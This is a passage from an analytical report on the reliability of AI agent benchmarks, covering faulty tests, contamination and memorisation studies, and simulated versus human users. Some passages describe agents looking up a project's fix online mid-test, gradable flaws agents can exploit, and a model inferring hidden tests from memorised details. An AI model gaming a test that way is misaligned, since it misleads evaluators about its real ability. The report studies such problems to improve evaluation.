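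These error rates also differ from the share of unusable test tasks. An unnecessary call makes a poor training example, but it does not stop an agent from fulfilling the request, and ToolBench's test requests have no reference solution. The requests that the tools cannot fulfil are the most relevant to testing. ChatGPT wrote both collections, so how demanding the job was apparently had a large effect on the error rate. ToolBench's requests can need five calls to real interfaces with unclear documentation, while ToolAlpaca's need at most two and come with documentation that ChatGPT had tidied.

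### Tests that an agent wrote

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) used a model to write tests that compare an agent's program with a real one. The tested agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but not its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 original programs range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. To create the tests, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 studied each program's source code, ran the program and wrote tests that record its behaviour. About a fifth of the tests come from the projects' own test suites. The median task has 770 tests.

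This method avoids many wrong answers because Yang and colleagues discard any test that the real program does not pass every time. They also discard tests that a dummy program passes. An automatic filter for weak tests, such as those that only check that the program exits normally, had already cut the share that a dummy could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. Four models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking did not change.

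These checks cannot show whether a test is fair. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, which the tested agent can't see, so a test may concern behaviour that nobody would think to try. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and reported no tests of undocumented commands or options. But *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a forum post, points out that the tests for seqtk, a program for biological sequences, use two subcommands that the supplied documentation does not mention. The audit therefore missed something, though one case is little evidence of how common the fault is.

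Even rare faults of this kind matter because ProgramBench counts a task as solved only if every test passes. If one test in 1,000 were unfair, and unfair tests occurred independently, a task with 770 tests would have only a 46% chance of having no unfair tests (0.999⁷⁷⁰). None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested solved any task. According to Snorkel AI's interview with Yang, a GPT model solved at least one task soon after the release, so the benchmark is not impossible.

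A comment on the forum post raises a less serious concern. In one task, the real program fails 79 tests, about 10% of the total. The benchmark's files mark these tests as ignored, so they should not affect the score. They show that the test-writing agent made many mistakes and that running the real program caught them.

*ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks from the vendor Vetto, addresses four problems: duplicated tests, poor environments, grading that agents can exploit, and unfairness. Duplicates distort partial scores because an agent that gets one behaviour right earns credit for it many times. Vetto has several models write tests independently, removes the repeats, and uses agents to find and repair faults before people make the final decision. Because Vetto has a commercial interest, its list of problems is a guide to what an independent auditor should check, not a measurement of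 how common they are. Higher scores on the vetted set could not be used to measure how much the flaws had lowered scores on the original set, because the tasks are different.

### Faults in collected software tasks

SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks come from the history of real software projects. Developers wrote the code and tests for their own purposes, and people later wrote an instruction for each task. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, for reasons given in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

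An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. Agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspect task and found 249 broken. In one example, the instruction shows a line that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly fails.

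Agents can pass some of the broken tasks. If they always failed them, no model could score much above 70%, but frontier models had reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. In others, an agent may happen to do what the hidden test requires, or may remember the original fix.

OpenAI attributes the faults to how the problem reports and tests were written. Developers write problem reports for each other and can ask for clarification. The tests check for one particular fix, and their writers had no reason to make them accept every other valid fix.

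Dan and colleagues set out to repair the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding which of the reported faults were real. They could correct an instruction, but they did not change a test to match it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the corrected task from its text. The correction stayed only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Together with a final review of the whole set, this work led them to repair 391 tasks and discard 89:

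| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grading set-up or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks, or 66%, overstates how many had been giving wrong verdicts. For 223 of them, the only specific repair was to the grading files, often so that the checker ran only the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. This prevents crashes and timeouts, but many of these tasks may have worked well enough before. Other repairs made a large difference. All the earlier agent set-ups had failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions needed correcting, but after the corrections, every frontier system solved 15.

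On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of eleven systems scored 87.2%. The auditors had examined failed runs only from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. That part of the audit could find only faults that made those two models fail, so the repairs may have raised their scores more than other systems' scores.

Auditors must recheck solutions that passed to find tests that accept bad ones. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 repairs that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from its 30 best agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put the agent in fifth place.

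Stronger tests can be unfair as well, if they demand details that the instruction never required. *TestJack* (2026) defines the room for a fair extra test. Let T be the behaviour that the original tests check, P the behaviour that the instruction requires, and G the behaviour of the reference solution. In a well-formed task,

T ⊆ P ⊆ G.

An auditor who doubts a pass should look for a test of something the task description requires but the original tests don't check. A test of something found only in the reference solution would reject valid solutions. In 141 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, even the original tests require something the description doesn't state.

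Careful human review does not prevent all such faults. Tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, received an average of three hours of human review each, according to *Every benchmark is broken*. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists eight tasks with too few resources for at least one valid approach, and one whose instructions specified a different database language from the one its tests required. Another nine tasks broke because outside software changed after the review, so reviewers could not have caught these faults. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench contains fixes to 19 tasks.

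### A correct answer read at the wrong time

A checker can give wrong verdicts even when the task and the reference solution are sound. τ-bench's checker works out the correct end state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution, and it leaves the database in that state. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that his own evaluation program scored each run again after this step, so it was comparing the reference solution with itself. In the Mei Davis task, the database would have shown the water bottle as returned whatever the agent had done.

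The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. τ-bench's own program reads the result only once, so its scores are unaffected.

Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed this fault immediately, because it would have passed almost every database check. Chen's proposed checks include running such an agent and confirming that scoring a run twice gives the same verdict and leaves the database unchanged. When he tested this proposal by planting defects in checkers, the checks caught 54 of 57 distinguishable cases.

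### How faulty tasks distort a score

Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks cannot be passed and 5% pass any agent, which leaves 85% sound. An agent that solves 80% of the sound tasks scores 0.85 × 80% + 5% = 73%. In general, if *u* is the share of impossible tasks, *v* the share that pass anyone, and *p* the agent's success rate on sound tasks,

measured score = (1 − *u* − *v*)*p* + *v*.

| Success on sound tasks | Measured score | Share of failures due to impossible tasks |
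| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 39% | 16% |
| 80% | 73% | 37% |
| 98% | 88.3% | 85% |

The weak agent's score is almost right because the two kinds of fault nearly cancel out. For the strongest agent, faults in the benchmark cause most of the remaining failures. Auditors therefore find more faults as agents improve, and a benchmark on which good agents all score around 88% may be unable to measure further improvement.

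In this example, the faults shrink the gaps between agents but cannot change their order, because they affect every agent equally. Real faults often affect agents unequally. A test that requires two spaces may fail one agent and pass another that happens to add an extra space, and weak tests most help agents that produce plausible but incomplete work. Both Yu and colleagues and Chen found that the order of agents changed, so inverting the formula is not enough to recover a true ranking.

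### Do synthetic tasks have more faults?

Tasks can be faulty even when people write them. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, also report that expert-written tasks often contain unstated assumptions and brittle grading that human reviewers cannot reliably catch. But these audits do not show whether people or models produce more faults.

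The 84% for ToolBench and the 30% for SWE-Bench Pro, for example, are not comparable. The first counts any flaw in a training example from 2023, including an unnecessary tool call, while the second counts only serious faults in test tasks. Even for SWE-Bench Pro, the rate is 12% if it covers only the tasks that Dan and colleagues discarded, 27% or 34% in OpenAI's two reviews, and 66% if it includes every repaired task. The choice of definition could easily affect the rate more than whether the tasks are synthetic or human-written.

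The benchmarks also differ in task difficulty, how the checkers work and how much effort the auditors made. Some can't be classified by a single origin. ProgramBench combines human-written programs with mostly model-written tests, and SWE-Bench Pro combines collected code with instructions that people wrote for the benchmark.

A fair comparison would have people and models write tasks for the same environment, on the same subjects and at similar difficulty, with the same kind of checker and the same review budget. Auditors would not know who wrote each task. They would use one definition of a fault, run the same agents on every task, and keep separate counts of correct solutions that fail and incorrect solutions that pass. They would also count the tasks each side discarded, since a strict filter can make a careless writer look reliable.

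For twelve ProgramBench programs, developers had written tests of the whole program's behaviour, so these programs already have both a human-written and a mostly generated set of tests. Yang and colleagues compared how much of the code each set runs. The mostly generated set ran more on six programs and fell more than 10 points short on four. But a test can run a line of code without checking that it works. Researchers could go further by grading the same agents' programs with both sets. Where the results differ, experts could decide which is correct without knowing which set produced each one.

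## Studies of contamination and of attempts to avoid it

Agents pass some of SWE-Bench Pro's broken tasks, possibly because they remember the original fix. Remembering a fix can also raise scores on sound tasks, and an audit of the checker won't reveal this, because the remembered fix solves the problem. To judge how much of a score comes from recall, researchers have to find out what material a model could have seen and whether it uses that material.

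### How tasks and answers leak

Collected tasks are the most exposed to contamination. SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 popular Python projects whose problem reports, fixes and tests were online before the benchmark existed. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, for the contents of six bug-fixing benchmarks. The Stack v2 contained all 12 projects and 78.9% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Model developers prefer recent copies of popular projects, and a copy from 2023 usually still contains a fix from 2020.

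Publishing a benchmark creates further copies of its answers. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes how teams that enter SWE-bench's public rankings submit their agents' output and logs. Those agents' solutions may therefore be online too. Answers also appear in online discussions. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), which tests models on questions about software projects, found that some of the models' answers matched those on the programming forum Stack Overflow almost word for word.

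An agent can also find the answer during the test. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) mentions a fault in SWE-bench that left a project's later history in the environment, where agents could look up the fix. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) removed such history from its coding tasks but had to leave internet access on. Two agents looked for the project's code online in 4 of 210 trials, and failed all four. Sometimes the problem report itself contains the solution, which an earlier manual check, cited by Song, found for about a third of successful repairs. A model with no memory of the benchmark can benefit from either kind of leak, so testing its memory would not detect these leaks.

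### Signs that a model remembers

One way to test whether a model has memorized a benchmark is to ask for details it could not easily work out. According to Song, a study by Liang and colleagues found that models could name the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark. Much of the 76% may therefore be guesswork, since a report about a login problem probably concerns a file with "auth" in its name.

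*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests for leakage by showing a model only a task's identifier and fragments of its problem report. Human experts then decide whether to reveal more or ask it for more concrete details. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled parts of the fix or tests for more than 18%. The second figure is stronger evidence, because a model can guess the name of a file or function more easily than the lines of a fix.

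Researchers can also compare an agent's finished work with the reference solution. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build whole programs from a specification. It splits the generated code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens (words and symbols) and measures what share of them also occur in the original project. This share exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks for three recent Claude models. It never did for eight other models, so phrases that all programmers use cannot explain the difference.

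SWE Atlas has 284 tasks by professional engineers, including writing tests and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The engineers wrote new instructions, but the refactoring solutions come from public projects. Raghavendra and colleagues took the sets of lines that the agent (A) and the reference solution (B) add, and calculated their Jaccard similarity:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

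Among passing refactoring solutions, the Jaccard similarity (J) between the solution's added lines and the reference's averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For test writing, the averages were between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues take the refactoring figures to mean that the solutions share a third to a half of their added lines with the reference, which understates the overlap. J is the number of shared lines divided by the number of distinct lines in the two solutions combined. If two solutions each add 100 lines and share 67, they contain 133 distinct lines, so J is only 0.50. For solutions of equal length, an average of 0.51 therefore means that about two thirds of the added lines are shared.

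Even that much overlap doesn't prove memorisation, because refactoring often moves existing lines and 64% of these instructions specify how other code must be able to call the result. The averages don't rule out copying either. If a quarter of Opus's passing solutions were exact copies and the rest had a similarity of 0.35, the average would still be 0.51. Raghavendra and colleagues say that the distribution does not fit verbatim copying, but they publish only averages, and they acknowledge that their check cannot prove that there was no contamination. A model could also remember which files to change and how to divide up the code, then write different lines.

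Song's own method looks for repeated identical answers, on the assumption that a model's wording and approach will vary between sessions if it works out a solution but not if it recalls one. Song gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified tasks in five separate sessions each. On two tasks, all five answers were identical and matched the reference fix closely or exactly. The model gave them within six seconds, without any analysis and without having seen the project's code, and they passed the tests. On a third task, the answers were almost identical but unlike the reference fix. Answers to the other six tasks varied.

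Simple problems can also lead to identical answers. One of the two tasks concerns a faulty pattern for checking usernames, and the problem report seems to include the corrected pattern, so a model could copy it five times without having seen the task before. Fewer than half of the agents on public rankings solved each of Song's control tasks, so answers to those tasks had more room to vary. A fairer control would use equally simple problems that appeared after the model's training.

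Researchers can also test for contamination by comparing a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier tasks, it may have memorised them. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, cites Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming-contest problems published before 5 September 2021, but none of those published afterwards. A smaller gap could just mean that the later problems are harder, which researchers can check by running an older model that could have seen neither set. The cutoff is also often uncertain. Where developers had not published one, Wu and colleagues assumed it was three months before the model's release.

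### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI intended SWE-bench Verified, released in 2024, as a clean version of SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked tasks as reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

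To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% turned out to have serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asks a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the instruction never mentions.
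- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour outside the instruction. One original fix repaired three faults in a mathematical function. The instruction describes one of them, but the tests check all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 often failed them, so the rate of faulty tasks is presumably lower among the other 362. The faulty tasks still make up about 16% of the benchmark. If agents without inside knowledge could pass none of them, they could score at most about 84%.

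OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the instruction doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the option, correctly placed it in version 4.1 of the Django web framework, and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it.

The two problems combine here because memory may be the only practical way to pass when the tests check for a name the task doesn't state. On a well-specified task, a capable agent doesn't need to remember the fix. If all 31 successes came from leaked information, they would have added about six points to GPT-5.2's score.

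OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three other models for memorized details of every task. GPT-5 was given the reference fix and had 15 turns to draw out these details. One model judged the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its fix from the task's identifier alone, and GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the instruction. These results show that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not to how many, because OpenAI does not report how many tasks produced strong evidence of this kind.

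The example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model recalled a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix deletes those lines, so any agent working on the task would find them in the unrepaired project. Opus 4.5 had evidently trained on the project's code, but this doesn't show that it remembered the solution. This was also one of the tasks for which Song got varied answers from Opus 4.6.

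OpenAI's probing also found leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, but they were rarer, and no model reproduced a complete fix. According to Raghavendra and colleagues, Anthropic instead continued to report SWE-bench results but left out tasks that showed signs of memorisation.

### How much leaked fixes raise scores

Excluding suspect tasks is also how Wu and colleagues estimate the effect on scores. BenchChecker first tests whether a model has trained on a project. It gives the model the beginning of a passage that recurs in the project's code and checks whether the model can supply a rare word that comes next. If chance alone would produce a correct word with probability P₀, the probability of at least *k* correct words in *n* independent attempts is

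p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

If P₀ is 10%, six correct words in 20 attempts would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The full method also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.

BenchChecker then flags a task if its fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. On open models with known training data, the method usually separated exposed tasks from unexposed ones and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the unexposed ones. A flag means the model probably had the fix in its training data, though it may not have memorized it.

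Wu and colleagues applied this to the ten best submissions on SWE-bench Verified and on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark. Excluding the flagged tasks lowered all 20 scores. The largest relative falls they report are 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, or about eight and nine percentage points. The table shows the highest-scoring submission on each benchmark and the one with the largest fall. The last column gives an estimate, based on their published counts, of the score on unflagged tasks if these had the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the full benchmark.

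| Submission | All tasks | Unflagged tasks | Relative fall | Unflagged, original mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified: TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 77.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 11.8% | 65.1% |
| Multi-SWE-bench: SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9% | 20.7% | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Multi-SWE-bench: SWE-agent with Llama 4 | 15.6% | 6.9% | 55.9% | 6.4% |

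On SWE-bench Verified, part of the fall occurs because the unflagged tasks are harder. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the unflagged tasks. Adjusting for this reduces the fall to about one point for Doubao-Seed and five for Claude. The adjustment makes almost no difference on Multi-SWE-bench, but the numbers there are small. Llama 4 solved only four of its 58 unflagged tasks.

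The two groups may differ in other ways. In the first step, Wu and colleagues found every project in the training data of every closed model they studied, so flags for these models depend entirely on whether the fix survived. Developers later rewrote the code for most of the unflagged tasks, and code that needs rewriting may be harder to repair in ways that the difficulty ratings don't capture. Some unflagged fixes may also have reached the models through older copies of the project.

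A model can recall a large share of SWE-bench Verified tasks and still gain only a few points. For example, if it remembers 18% of the fixes perfectly but would have solved 75% of those tasks anyway, memory adds only 0.18 × 0.25, or 4.5 percentage points. The top ten submissions also all solved the same 61 unflagged tasks and all failed the same 30 flagged tasks, often because they edited the wrong part of the code.

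Removing the flagged tasks does not change the order of the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, apart from two ties, so leakage appears to have affected the leading systems' absolute scores more than their ranking. Some agreement between the two rankings is inevitable, however, because the full benchmark includes the unflagged tasks. On Multi-SWE-bench, removing the flagged tasks moves one submission from joint fourth to second.

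Wu and colleagues also report that the effect is shrinking, from a relative fall of 42.5% for GPT-4 to 10.3% for GPT-5 and 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, which they see as a sign that newer models generalise better. But losing the same number of points is a smaller relative fall when the starting score is higher. In percentage points, the fall shrank much less, from 9.5 for GPT-4 to 7.4 for GPT-5.

### Generated tasks as a remedy

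A newly generated task has no published fix or online discussion, so its solution can't have leaked into training data in the most obvious ways. But the model that generated the task was trained on public problems and may reproduce them in new wording.

*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to create short Python exercises by altering or combining existing problems, then to write a solution and tests for each new one. In one example, "find the sum of an array" becomes finding the sum of an array that may contain nested lists at any depth. The new wording may not appear in the original collection, but the exercise is common and has many published solutions, so a model may have seen one in training.

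Garg and colleagues measure novelty with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They turn each problem's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare how the new problems (q) and the original ones (p) are distributed:

novelty = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)] dx.

Novelty is high if many new problems lie where the original collection has few. But p describes only the original collection, not the training data of GPT-4o or the tested models, so a problem could count as highly novel even if it duplicates something on another website. Garg and colleagues state that their work does not directly address how to make contamination-free benchmarks.

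Their quality filter also favours familiar problems. It keeps a problem only if GPT-4o's solution passes GPT-4o's tests, and novelty fell after filtering. Garg and colleagues attribute the fall to memorisation, because the model has more trouble with problems unlike those it has seen. Judging by the number of problems in the later tests, 539 of 1,002 survived in one collection, but only 219 of 1,007 did when the prompt asked for harder ones. The filter is useful for correctness, and 96% to 98% of sampled problems passed a human check. But it has the same drawback as AgentSynth's rule of keeping only steps that its own agent completed.

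Once designers release a set of generated tasks, it can enter training data like any other benchmark. Designers can then generate a replacement, but they have to check the new tasks, and scores on the two sets may not be comparable.

### What the alternatives give up

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, which Song lists among the responses to SWE-bench Verified's problems, keep adding recent bug reports and their fixes. A task that is newer than a model's training data cannot have leaked into it, and these are bugs that people needed to fix. But because the test keeps changing, two models tested months apart may face tasks of different difficulty unless someone runs both on the same tasks. Each new batch is also small. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Reviewers also have little time to check new tasks, which can have the same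 poor tests as old ones.

Private test sets can remain unchanged for longer. OpenAI now recommends tasks that experts write in private, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders can't inspect a private set, so users have to trust its owner to find faults. Because τ-bench's tasks were public, Zhu and colleagues could expose its weakness to an agent that does nothing. Testing a model through its developer's online service still sends the task instructions to that developer, though not the reference solutions.

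Task templates can be public without giving away the answers if their values change. Roig's benchmark for the AI company Kamiwaza has 19 templates for office work, such as finding total sales in a database. A program fills each template with random values and creates matching files, so memorising one version's answer doesn't help with the next. Each template has 30 versions, for a total of 570 tasks.

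The 570 tasks still come from only 19 templates. If a model solved either all or none of the versions of each template, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 22 points as an estimate of its score on other office tasks of this sort. With 570 independent tasks, the margin would be four points. Roig's published intervals account for variation between repeated runs but not for the choice of templates. He also acknowledges that changing the values in a task can change how hard it is.

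Roig found that newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones on this benchmark, although they do on conventional tests, and he suspects contamination. But the conventional tests also measure different skills, so the disagreement is weak evidence of contamination. Changing the values within one set of tasks is more informative, and *RepoReasoner* (2026) does this with questions about what a piece of code will output. All seven models scored 3 to 9 percentage points lower on versions with rewritten inputs and outputs, though the new values may have made some questions harder.

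Estevam (2026), in *TEA-Bench-BR*, built a more direct test of whether memory overrides instructions. In this benchmark, partly the work of an AI coding assistant, agents write programs that score clinical questionnaires. One group of tasks uses the PHQ-9, a well-known questionnaire about depression whose scoring rules are in the public domain. The tasks come in three versions:

| Version | Name and order of questions | Cut-off scores |
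| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | PHQ-9 | Original |
| Synthetic | Invented name, shuffled questions | Altered |
| Trap | PHQ-9 | Altered, as in the synthetic version |

If the instruction moves the threshold for moderate depression from 10 to 12, a program that still uses 10 would show that the model followed its memory instead of the instruction. Estevam tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and found no case of this among 48 comparable errors by the larger model and 33 by the smaller one. The larger model solved every version, apart from a few strict checks on the type of input. The smaller one solved 88.9% of the real and synthetic tasks and 83.3% of the traps.

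A famous name therefore did not lead these two models to ignore clearly stated rules. What a model remembers can affect the result more when the instruction leaves something out, as in the `edit_only` task. The altered rules also make the task less realistic, because no clinic would want a PHQ-9 with invented thresholds. Estevam's fictitious questionnaires avoid that conflict, and the generator can replace them if they leak. After regenerating all 144 tasks, Estevam planted 1,969 errors in correct programs, and the new hidden tests caught all but one.

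### Memory of an answer and practice on a type of task

Estevam points out that such a generator can also supply training tasks with automatic rewards. A model that has practised on thousands of generated questionnaires will probably do better on a new one, even if it has never seen the answer. Using fresh tasks therefore prevents a model from recalling answers, but not from benefiting from practice on similar tasks.

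τ²-Bench's telephone-support tasks provide a clear example. Barres and Dong left 2,171 of their generated combinations of phone faults out of the benchmark. A developer could train a model on those without showing it a single test task. The model could still learn every fault and its repair, and might then pass without reading the manual that the tasks are supposed to make it follow. Newly generated combinations of the same faults would not reveal this. Recall tests and comparisons with the reference solution probably wouldn't either, because the model would have no particular answer to repeat.

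A model that has practised these phone problems would be useful to a company whose customers have exactly those problems, but its score is a less reliable estimate of how well it follows unfamiliar manuals. To test that, designers would have to write new faults with new repairs, and ideally a manual for a different product.

SWE Atlas tests coding agents on work other than bug fixing. The best system solves only 43% of tasks, far below the best scores on SWE-bench Verified. This gap can't be used to measure how much models benefit from practice on bug fixes, because SWE Atlas also grades more strictly. Its refactoring tasks require code that is cleanly organised as well as working, and every model would pass 60% to 80% of them if only the tests counted. To isolate the effect of practice, researchers could train two copies of a model, only one of them on bug-fixing tasks, and compare how much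 each improves on new bug fixes and on other coding work graded the same way.

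## Experiments that replace simulated users with people

A new task that no model has trained on can still give a misleading score if its simulated customer behaves unlike real ones. In a benchmark such as τ-bench, the simulated user determines when the agent learns each fact, how the request is worded, how the user responds to the agent's mistakes, and when the conversation ends. The checker scores only the result, so a pass counts the same even if the simulated customer was unusually helpful.

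*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how a person and GPT-4o played the same customer in a τ-bench task, Daiki Johnson, who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to try again with a customer ID, and later could not tell the agent which order it was. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences, said it did not remember the order number, and then confirmed the order, the item and the refund method in one message. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

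An agent that is bad at asking for missing details might pass when GPT-4o plays the user but fail when a person does. To measure how much this matters, researchers keep the task, agent and checker the same and replace the simulated user with a person. Apart from chance, any difference in the success rate then comes from the change of user.

### Eighteen shop tasks in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customer with people in 18 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To select the 18, they first ran the shop tasks five times each with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from never solved to always solved. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four tasks. They had to stick to the facts in their instructions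 but could otherwise write as they normally would.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, compared with 50.0% in the simulated runs. This gap is hard to interpret because the researchers picked equal numbers of tasks with simulated success rates of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, which guaranteed a simulated average of 50%.

The score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two other models gave results in between. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, which could explain part of the difference. These rates are higher than 45.2% at least partly because the full set contains a larger share of easy tasks.

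The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, by their own description. The agent did worse with the second group at every age:

| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

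The overall gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The 19-point gap among the oldest participants is less certain, because only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent also called the right tool with the wrong details more often for speakers of that dialect (in 39.0% of tasks, against 25.2%), which would fit with misunderstood requests. But the two groups may differ in more than dialect. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers could reword the same messages in each one and see whether the agent's success changes.

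In the other three countries, where all participants were under 35, success ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries. A benchmark with one standard simulated user produces a single success rate, so it cannot show when an agent serves some groups worse than others.

### Calibration error

A simulation can have the right average success rate and still be wrong about which tasks are hard. Seshadri and colleagues therefore sort tasks into groups by difficulty and compare success rates within each group. If hᵢ is the success rate with people in group i, sᵢ the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ the group's share of the human conversations, then

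calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|.

For example, with two groups of equal size:

| Group | Simulated users | People | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy tasks | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

Both averages are 50%, but the calibration error is 10 points. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Chance differences don't cancel either, so even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error above zero in a small study.

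The calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points, and most of it came from two groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved 60% of the time in simulation. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

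Regression to the mean probably explains part of the first gap. The hardest group contains tasks the agent failed five times in a row, and some of those failures were bad luck, so the agent would do better in new runs even with the same simulated user. Yao and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o on the shop tasks (61% success on one attempt, 25% for eight successes out of eight) allow a rough estimate of this improvement. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, that matches both figures, the agent would succeed about 13% of the time in further runs of a task it had failed five times out of five. Luck could account for about 13 of the 31 points.

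By the same estimate, the agent would still succeed about 60% of the time on tasks it had solved three times out of five, so regression to the mean does not explain the fall to 39.0%. But that group has only three tasks and 15 simulated conversations, so its 60% has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The study gives some evidence of poor calibration, but weaker evidence than the 15.1-point figure suggests.

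Too few runs also undermine a follow-up experiment. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that small prompt changes affect task difficulty. But with only five runs per task, the beta estimate implies that about 11 tasks would have moved even if the prompt had stayed the same.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

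Zhou and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 451 US participants and all 165 shop and airline tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2. Three people played the customer in each task, and 31 language models played the same customers.

The people wrote shorter and blunter messages than the models. The table compares them with GPT-4o, whose figures are typical of the differences in cooperation and tone:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
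| --- | --- | --- |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

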